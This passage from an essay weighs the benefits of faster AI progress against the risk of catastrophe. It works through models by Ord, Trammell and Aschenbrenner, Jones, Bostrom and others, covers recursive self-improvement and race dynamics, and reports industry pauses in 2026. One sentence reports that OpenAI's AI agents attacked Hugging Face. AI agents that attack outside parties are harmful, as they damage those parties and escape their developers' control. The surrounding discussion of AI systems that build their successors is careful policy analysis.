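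If AI's benefits are as large as its promoters expect, compensating the people who lose out should be affordable. In the example, compensation takes a fifth of the gains. But raising the money might delay the benefits. On Allen's account of Engels' pause, taxing the mill owners to support the weavers would have delayed the later rise in wages. The weavers would still have had the stronger complaint if the delay had deprived the next generation of some comforts, but perhaps not if it had led to deaths.

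## Is faster progress still better once the risk of catastrophe is counted?

The cost-of-delay argument compares people who die waiting for a technology with people whom the technology kills. But some technologies might kill everyone. Philosophers call human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, an "existential catastrophe". Even a small chance of one could outweigh the benefits of a great many cures.

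In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what we would gain by advancing all progress by a year, including progress in laws and moral ideas. If life keeps getting better, people at every later date seem to gain. But humanity will end one day, and Ord shows that the value of the advance depends on whether it also brings that end closer.

Humanity might end at a date that doesn't depend on how quickly we invent things, such as when the Sun burns out. In that case, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which may be much higher. But people might instead end their own history, for example by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone. If they invent everything a year early, they also die a year early, so they lose a year at today's quality without gaining one later. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track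 on an album that keeps improving.

### A worked example

Suppose we can measure humanity's quality of life with a single number. It starts at 50 and rises by 1 a year for 100 years, and then humanity ends. The average is 100, so the total over the century is 10,000. If we advance progress by a year, quality starts at 51 instead:

- With a fixed end, it rises from 51 to 151 over 100 years. The average is 101 and the total is 10,100.
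- With an end that moves, it rises from 51 to 150 over 99 years. The average is 100.5 and the total is 9,949.5.

So we gain 100 or lose 50.5. If p is the chance that the end moves, the expected change is

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 50.5

This is positive when p is below 100/150.5, or about 66 percent. Someone who thinks the two kinds of ending are equally likely should therefore want to advance progress.

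The threshold depends on how good life will be at the end. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows that for a short advance only two levels of quality matter, today's (v₀) and the final one (v₁). A year's advance gains about v₁ − v₀ if the end is fixed and loses about v₀ if it moves, so the expected change is positive when

p < 1 − v₀/v₁

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, the threshold is 90 percent. If they are a hundred times as good, it is 99 percent. A better future makes the extra year more valuable, but the possible loss is still only one year like this one.

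This weakens Ord's challenge considerably, as he acknowledges in a footnote, where he calls it a promising way to save the expected value of progress. He never claimed that advancing progress is bad, only that nobody had shown it to be good. Defenders of progress usually cite the last two centuries of rising life expectancy, but the repaired argument requires them to show two things that history can't establish: that life will be far better just before the end than it is today, and that there is a real chance the end doesn't depend on what we do.

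The final years also might not be the best ones. Ord imagines a civilisation that spreads through space and then slowly declines as the stars go out. Its last year could be worse than ours even if its peak was magnificent, in which case an extra year at the end would be worth very little.

Discounting the future doesn't make the usual argument work either. If people give less weight to later well-being, they can favour getting the benefits of progress sooner even when this also brings humanity's end forward, but Ord objects that this amounts to taking from future people to benefit present ones. Cowen can't use this defence because he refuses to discount well-being.

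The essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that civilisations with a fixed end are probably the most valuable ones, because they must have spread widely and governed themselves well to last that long. It concludes that we should act as if we belong to one of them. This is plausible, but in Ord's formula the gain depends on how good the final year is, not on the total value of the future. A civilisation that lasts a billion years at a level barely above ours would gain almost nothing from an early start. The essay also concedes that we should slow down if moving ends are 15 times as likely as fixed ones and fixed-end worlds are only ten times as valuable. If "ten times" refers to the quality of the final year, Ord's formula gives the same result, because the chance of a moving end would be about 94 percent, above the 90 percent threshold.

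### When speed changes the risk

In the analysis so far, faster progress changes only the date of a catastrophe, not the chance that one happens. In the example, advancing progress by a year was worth 100 out of a total value of 10,000. An extra 1 percent risk of immediate extinction would cancel that gain, even if the end date were fixed.

The longer humanity's future might be, the less extra risk of extinction it takes to cancel out the benefit of faster progress. Ord calculates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing progress by a year would be worth about as much as raising our chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million. On that estimate, a company that brought all progress forward by a year but added a one in 100,000 chance of extinction would do about ten times as much harm as good.

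A permanent acceleration is also riskier than a one-off advance. If progress in the example runs 1 percent faster for ever, the total rises to 10,050 with a fixed end but falls to about 9,901 with an end that moves. The gain is 50 and the loss is 99, so the acceleration is worthwhile only if the chance of a moving end is below about a third, compared with two-thirds for a one-off advance. When the end moves, a one-off advance skips a year like the present, while a permanent acceleration also leaves people less time to enjoy the best years. Ord doubts that many accelerations are permanent, because someone else would usually have made the same breakthrough later. For example, people in at least five parts of the world took up farming independently.

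### Growing out of danger

Faster progress could also make us safer. Suppose nuclear weapons carry a 1 percent chance of extinction every year until we find a reliable way to prevent their use, and finding it takes 50 years. Our chance of surviving until then is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent. If we find it a year sooner, the chance rises to 0.99^49, or about 61.1 percent. Ord agrees that advancing progress could be good if it skips a year of risk in this way.

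In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, built a model of economic growth around this idea. He suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy ourselves but not yet enough wealth to spend much on safety. He later revised the work with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why faster growth could reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk in each of the next few years. We would spend less time at each level of technology, and we would sooner be rich enough to pay for safety.

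The second reason is that people who already have plenty get little from consuming more, but they still have everything to lose by dying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the annual risk in a recent version of the model as

m = k × C^ε × x^β

Here C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and k, ε and β are constants. Suppose output doubles and people put the whole increase into safety. Consumption stays the same and x halves. If β is 2, the risk falls to a quarter of its earlier level. In the model, risk therefore rises while a society is getting rich and falls once it is rich. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed one.

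If growing twice as fast halves the time we need to become safe, it improves our chance of survival only when it less than doubles the annual risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that we need 100 years at the current rate and face a 0.5 percent risk each year. Our chance of surviving is about 61 percent. If we grow twice as fast, we need only 50 years. Our chance improves to 67 percent if the faster growth raises the annual risk to 0.8 percent, but falls to 55 percent if it raises the risk to 1.2 percent.

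In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that stopping growth would be safe, since existing nuclear weapons would remain. But it also means that growth can be too fast, so it doesn't support growing as fast as possible.

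Critics have attacked several of the model's assumptions. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 paper, cites the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world. In reality, a company that takes a risk with everyone's lives keeps the profits and bears only a tiny part of the danger. Its owners could still race a competitor even if they were immensely rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough.

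The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, according to a *Summary* of his paper. The worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. If someone learns how to make a deadly virus, consuming less doesn't make the rest of us safer.

A reader discussing *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* raises another problem. If the risk is low now and will be very high at its peak, we might do better to stand still. For example, if we face a 0.01 percent risk each year by standing still and a 20 percent risk in total by going through the dangerous period, we could stand still for more than 2,200 years before running the same risk. Someone who cares about the next ten million years should still go through the dangerous period at some point, but needn't hurry. Aschenbrenner warned in 2020 that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy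 and research gets harder fast enough, there may be no growth rate that would save us.

Whether faster AI progress is safer largely depends on whether the danger comes from the time we spend at one stage of the technology or from moving to the next. If today's systems could help terrorists make weapons, every year without better defences is dangerous, and faster progress on defence would help. If the main danger is building a machine that nobody can control, we face it no matter when we build the machine, and building it sooner leaves less time to prepare.

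### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for adopting such technologies slowly. They assume that people will learn more about a technology's dangers over time, and that an industry that has adopted it may be unable to abandon it.

A simple example shows why this matters. A new technology would bring $10 million a year for ten years. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it does $300 million of damage instead, spread evenly over the decade. Researchers will find out which it is in a year. If nobody can give the technology up after adopting it, the expected results in millions are:

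- Adopt now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- Wait a year: 0.8 × 90 = 72

If people could give it up after the first year, adopting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. So the reason to wait is that they can't undo the mistake, and extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that people should adopt a very powerful technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the damage it does grows with its productivity and is large enough. They add that companies will adopt it too quickly if other people suffer part of the damage.

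This supports waiting only if people learn something while they wait. Supporters of speed can reply that people have to use an AI system in hospitals to find out how it behaves there. That is a good reason to use it first where mistakes are small and reversible, which is still slower than using it everywhere at once.

### How much danger is wealth worth?

Even if faster progress increases the risk of extinction, the extra wealth might be worth it. Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), and his answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

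He measures this with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, well-being follows the logarithmic curve that fits the happiness surveys. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, so even endless doublings would add only a limited amount. Economists commonly use both values.

Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. He values a year of life today at about six times what a person consumes in it. Each further year of AI then adds 10 percent to consumption and puts 1 percent of everyone's future at risk, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That gives very different plans:

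- With γ = 1, they should continue for 40 years. They end up about 55 times richer, if they survive, and have about a one in three chance of extinction.
- With γ = 2, they should stop after four or five years. They end up about 57 percent richer, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent.

With γ = 2, if we give a year of life at today's income a value of 6, a year with unlimited wealth has a value of only 7. Nobody should then accept more than a one in seven chance of death, even for unlimited wealth.

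The surveys that support γ = 1 compare people on ordinary incomes with people on high ones, so they don't show whether the curve continues for people 55 times richer than we are. They also measure how satisfied people are, which doesn't show how much of that satisfaction they would risk their lives for. Small changes in a curve that nobody can observe determine whether a one in three chance of extinction looks reasonable, so it would be reckless to rely on the higher figure.

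Jones finds that people should accept much more danger from AI if it also lengthens their lives. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra possessions do, and we are then weighing the lives AI could end against the years of life it could add.

### Everyone who might live, or only people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written two papers about this trade-off, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses roughly 100 trillion possible lives, even on cautious assumptions. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth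 a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive now. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person, and he assumes that it could cure ageing. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone stayed as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that we must launch it now or never, with a chance x that it kills everyone at once. Launching it lengthens the average life if

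(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The medical assumption does almost all the work here. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

We could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying per year before the launch, which gives an average of 40 years. So waiting another year makes sense only while a year of safety work reduces the risk by about as much as a year of ordinary deaths costs. If the risk starts at 50 percent, his formula gives:

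| Fall in risk each year, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent |

Waiting isn't worthwhile if it barely helps, and a short wait is enough if it helps a great deal. Bostrom calculates longer delays when he discounts future years or assumes that people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, and shorter ones when he assumes that life after the launch would also be more enjoyable.

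The constant death rate in Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76 percent of the world's population in a year, less than a third of the rate in his formula. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come near the end of that time. If we put 0.76 percent into the formula instead, the best delay in the second row rises from 9 years to 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 6 percent. Death rates among people alive today will rise as they get older, so the best delay on his other assumptions is probably between 9 and 20 years.

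In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers will make safety progress fastest just after they have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then test it directly. He sums up the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. But he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Governments might, for example, call a pause too early, make it permanent, or drive the work into secret military programs.

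The two papers differ because they measure the harm of waiting differently. For people alive now, the harm is mostly their own deaths. Humanity as a whole will replace those people, so the main harm to it is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, published in 2021, weighs that chance against the risk from AI. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year, and that safety work again cuts a 50 percent AI risk by a tenth each year. We should then wait about 38 years, until the AI risk has fallen below 1 percent. With the same safety research, people who care only about those now alive would launch when the risk reached 19 percent, by Bostrom's formula.

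### Is it surgery?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who don't play are safe, while all of us are going to die. He is right that doing nothing has terrible consequences, but a surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, and superintelligence would be an operation on everyone. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick, who have little time left, should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and he thinks giving priority to the worst-off would bring the best date forward.

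In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers objected that people care about more than their own years of life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does discuss concern for children, and that it is roughly balanced by concern for elderly parents. He also said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it may be part of a more complicated one. This second reply removes most of the contradiction with his 2003 paper, but it also means the 97 percent figure isn't his advice to humanity.

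Other readers pointed to fates worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. One complained that Bostrom treats the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence only as a side case. That chance matters a lot, because Bostrom calculates that if death rates from ageing were about to fall by 90 percent anyway, it might make sense to wait 50 years. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65, which is a reason to reject that case even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

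### A year of deaths against one percentage point

About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 60 million a year. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 82 million expected deaths. If a year's acceleration saved all 60 million people but added one percentage point of extinction risk, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. It would break even at an added risk of about 0.73 percentage points.

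This is a useful check on anyone who mentions only one of the two numbers, but it leaves out a great deal:

- **How many deaths AI could prevent.** Nobody expects it to prevent all 60 million as soon as it arrives. New medicines need trials, and poor countries often wait years for them.
- **How long the survivors would live.** Suppose that AI gave each of the 60 million another ten years, or 600 million years in total. The 82 million expected deaths would cost about 3.3 billion years, at 40 years each. But if AI really cured ageing, everyone would stand to lose about the same number of years, and the simple count of deaths would be fair.
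- **Everyone who might live later.** Extinction would prevent their lives as well, which is why Bostrom's first paper gives such a different answer.
- **Other catastrophes.** A year without more capable AI is also a year in which it can't help to prevent a pandemic or a war.
- **Suffering and freedom.** AI might relieve dementia or help a dictator, and neither effect appears in a count of deaths.
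- **Consent.** The 8.2 billion include people who would refuse the risk, and children who are too young to choose.

The comparison also assumes we know how a year's delay would change the risk. If developers spent the year testing their systems and fixing the problems they found, the risk might fall by far more than a point. But if one careful company stopped while its rivals carried on, the risk might stay the same or even rise.

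## What is speeding up AI development?

Whether a careful company's rivals would carry on without it depends on what is driving them. The speed of AI development has four common explanations. AI systems may be speeding up the research that produces better ones. Companies may be after profit. The people in charge may believe that growth is always good. Or firms and governments may fear losing to one another.

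All four could be true at once, but they make different predictions about what would slow AI development down:

| Explanation | What should slow it down | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds its own development | Keeping AI systems out of AI research | Freezing budgets and staff numbers |
| Profit | Worse returns for investors | Warnings that don't affect sales |
| Belief in growth | People changing their minds about growth | Disappointing profits, at least for a while |
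| Rivalry | An agreement that rivals can check | One company's good intentions |

### AI systems that help to build AI

Economists often study the first explanation with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, which for AI could mean how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

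R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort makes A grow about 41 percent faster. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so a high β means each advance makes the next one much slower.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them somebody hires. If AI systems do it instead, better technology also means more research. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

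A^(λ − β)

If the exponent is 0.2, progress accelerates, and each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the last (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87). If the first doubling took a year, A would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to prevent it. If the exponent is −0.3, each doubling takes 23 percent more time than the last, and after ten doublings the next one takes eight times as long as the first. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this model, though, progress could slow down even if AI did all the research on AI.

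Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call growth explosive if world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. At 30 percent a year, output would double about every 2.6 years. They cite an estimate that λ is only about a third of β for the American economy, so research sustained only by its own results would slow down quickly. But an economy can also spend its output on more machines and AI workers. Given that estimate, their formula implies that growth would keep accelerating if doubling the machines and AI workers, without improving technology, raised output by more than about 60 percent.

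Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that growth could pass 30 percent with no new technology if about $15,000 of computing could replace a worker and society invested a fifth of its income. Both results assume AI that can do most of the jobs people do, and the $15,000 figure rests on a guess about how much computing a human brain does. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against being confident in that estimate.

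### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress has become "self-sustaining". By this they mean that it would go on accelerating even if nobody added any more researchers or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

1. **How much algorithms improve when research effort rises.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort goes with a 1 percent improvement.
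2. **How much better algorithms raise a model's capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1 percent improvement adds about 0.065 points.
3. **How much an extra point speeds up research.** There is hardly any direct evidence on this.

With the first two numbers, the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the 15 percent threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

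On these figures, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to about 0.6 percent more research effort (0.09 × 6.5), which is too little to sustain an acceleration. But if the feedback stayed at that strength, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would with the same growth in researchers and chips but no help from AI. If companies stopped adding researchers and chips, progress would slow. So AI is probably speeding up its own development already, but mainly by multiplying the effect of money that people decide to spend.

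The calculation depends on the companies' own figures, which should be read with caution. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but a program can be twice as long without being any better. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, though such growth is easier if the share started close to zero. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with those of its models, a model called Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, but choosing well between two experiments is only one part of research.

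People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. In a later survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

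But the 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have helped much more than the first ones. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their estimate is very imprecise and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices progress speeding up, and that companies that share improvements can start it together even if none could alone. For example, if a 1 percent improvement at either of two companies adds 0.6 percent to its own research and 0.5 percent to its rival's, neither company's loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but when both improve by 1 percent, each gets 1.1 percent more research.

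### What could weaken the loop

An AI system that proposes a hundred experiments still needs computers to run them. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If experiments are the bottleneck, more capable researchers, whether human or AI, will spend more of their time waiting for experiments to run.

AI may also improve only some parts of AI development. Suppose that training a model has two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one step almost free, the whole process costs about half as much, and then progress stops until something improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI systems will probably get better first at tasks a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. We might then see major results in mathematics but very little change in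 hospitals or on building sites.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI research without setting off an explosion, because adding more AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. Measurements of β and of bottlenecks could eventually settle this, but the people best placed to take them currently work for AI companies and choose what to publish.

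### Money that arrives before the profits

AI companies' revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, investors fund most of the companies' spending because of what they expect future models to earn.

A forecast about AI can help bring about what it predicts. A company says that AI will soon build its own successors. Investors afraid of missing out give it billions, the company buys chips and hires researchers, and its models improve, which makes the forecast more believable to the next investors. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *RSI Is the New AGI* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest huge funding rounds for new companies went to ones built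 around this trend.

The forecasters may be sincere. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account of its own productivity, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Investment can make a forecast of AI progress come true only if more spending produces better AI, as it has so far. No amount of money would produce a perpetual motion machine. If investors lost confidence for a reason unrelated to the technology, such as a rise in interest rates, AI progress would probably slow.

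### Do companies have to grow?

Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation?*, review the arguments that capitalism forces companies to pursue growth and reject several of them. They reserve the term "growth imperative" for outside conditions that make a firm, person or state increase its economic efforts or face ruin. They call anything that pushes towards growth without threatening ruin a "growth driver".

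By this standard, the desire for profit isn't a growth imperative. A bakery that takes in $500,000 a year and spends $450,000 makes a profit of $50,000. If the owner spends all of it on holidays, the bakery can stay the same size for decades. The economist Philip Lawn said that the law of survival is "profit or die", not "grow or die". Richters and Siemoneit also find no growth imperative in competition alone, or in banks charging interest.

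When a competitor buys an oven that bakes bread for 20 percent less, our baker has to buy one too, or find customers who will pay extra for her bread. The new oven may pay for itself only if she sells more loaves, and in a few years somebody will invent a better one. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that technological innovation is what systematically forces firms to keep investing, and that few escape except in niches. The argument is plausible, but such niches are common. Many dentists and hairdressers, for example, make a living for 40 years without expanding.

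AI companies are in the opposite of a niche. A model that leads the field in March may look expensive and slow by September, and the company can't recover the cost of training it if customers have moved on. So profit becomes an imperative mainly through rivalry, and the two explanations are harder to separate than the table suggests. (Economic selection may also favour the fastest-growing firms, whatever their managers want.)

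Governments want growth partly to prevent unemployment. Suppose workers produce 2 percent more an hour each year. The country can then sell 2 percent more, everyone can work about 2 percent less, or about 2 percent of workers can lose their jobs. Governments collect much of their revenue from wages and pay benefits to the unemployed, so they fear job losses and usually try for growth. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that states depend on full employment and not on growth as such. Shorter hours can also keep everyone employed, as they did for the shirtmakers who went home at noon.

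*Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) describes firms and households as caught in a feedback loop of rising efficiency, which eliminates jobs that states then need growth to replace. A government that promotes AI to raise productivity could therefore increase its own need for growth. The article recommends limiting the use of natural resources and redistributing unearned income.

### Societies that must grow to stay the same

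In *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017) define a modern society as one that needs growth, new technology and constant cultural innovation just to preserve its institutions. They call this "dynamic stabilization" and compare capitalism to a bicycle, which stays upright only while it is moving. Without expansion, companies close, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and voters may stop trusting the government.

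They name three processes that keep society in motion. Markets take over more areas of life, such as public services and personal relationships. Transport, production and social change get faster. Governments expect citizens to be ever more active and take responsibility for their own health and careers. A fitness tracker that lowers its owner's insurance premium is an example of all three.

If this is right, people value growth partly because they live in a society where they suffer when it stops, and persuading them that they have enough wouldn't prevent that suffering. This would help explain why growth ideology survives so much criticism. Rosa and his co-authors also think the escalation eventually destroys the stability it was meant to protect, and they see signs of this in financial, ecological and psychological crises.

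The bicycle comparison doesn't explain why anyone would want AI to develop as fast as possible. A bicycle needs some speed to stay upright, but it doesn't have to keep going faster. Rosa and colleagues reply that each year's output has to exceed the last, but steady growth of 1 percent would meet that requirement. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s, and its political institutions have survived. At most, the theory explains why a government would be afraid of no growth at all.

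Executives' belief in technology also does not reliably predict what they will do. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* scored as extremely favourable to technology in Pérez-Urbina's study, but in 2026 Altman proposed limiting how intelligent AI may become.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Rivalry can make people go faster than any of them thinks wise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

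A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when no team minds who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

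s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50 percent | 0 |
| Five teams | 80 percent | 60 percent |

Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, and all would be safer if they slowed down together. But a team that slowed down alone would mostly help a less careful team win. Merging teams or building trust between them reduces the danger. So does a larger μ, which means that skill matters more and skipping precautions helps less.

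Teams can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows how capable anyone is. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent, because weak teams gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42 percent. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

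The model leaves out laws, contracts and customers, any of which might stop the race. Nor can a team change course if it discovers partway through that its AI is dangerous. The model also assumes that coming second is worth no more than coming last, although several AI companies now make money at the same time. It can help us understand the teams' incentives, but we shouldn't use it to estimate the risk.

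States can race too. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called growth in industrial and agricultural output the "battering ram" that would smash capitalism, and Western officials wanted faster growth partly to keep up. Neither side could decide on its own how much output was enough, because that depended on how much the other produced.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model with full information, in which the leader can take only the safety precautions its lead allows.

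In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. People were already talking about "pacing the frontier". Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, though he pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a standards body to test them.

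On 12 September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk also supported him. President Trump was sceptical. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it has since said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

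Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. Eleven days later, it said it had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the delay as at least six weeks and reports that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, denied that any safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

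The same day, OpenAI proposed a flexible cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before moving to each higher level of capability. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future to build it.

### How well the explanations fit

These events count against the idea that AI development no longer depends on human decisions. When companies told their staff to stop training a model, the training stopped. But Amodei takes the feedback loop seriously enough to want the law to make companies wait, at first for about 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he would also bar them from using any model for research into greater capability in the first 14 days after training it.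 He compares this ban to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The wait of 60 to 90 days would matter most if the feedback loop became very strong. If each generation of AI took 13 percent less time to build than the last, the gap between generations would shrink towards zero, but a compulsory 60-day wait would stop it from falling below 60 days. The wait would have much less effect while the gap is long. If a company now takes six months to produce each model, waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by at most a third to a half.

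If profit is driving AI development, we would expect a company to avoid delays that cost it money. Anthropic's shares rose by 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, but a stockbroker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major share index, so we can't tell whether investors minded the delay. Six weeks is also very short for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

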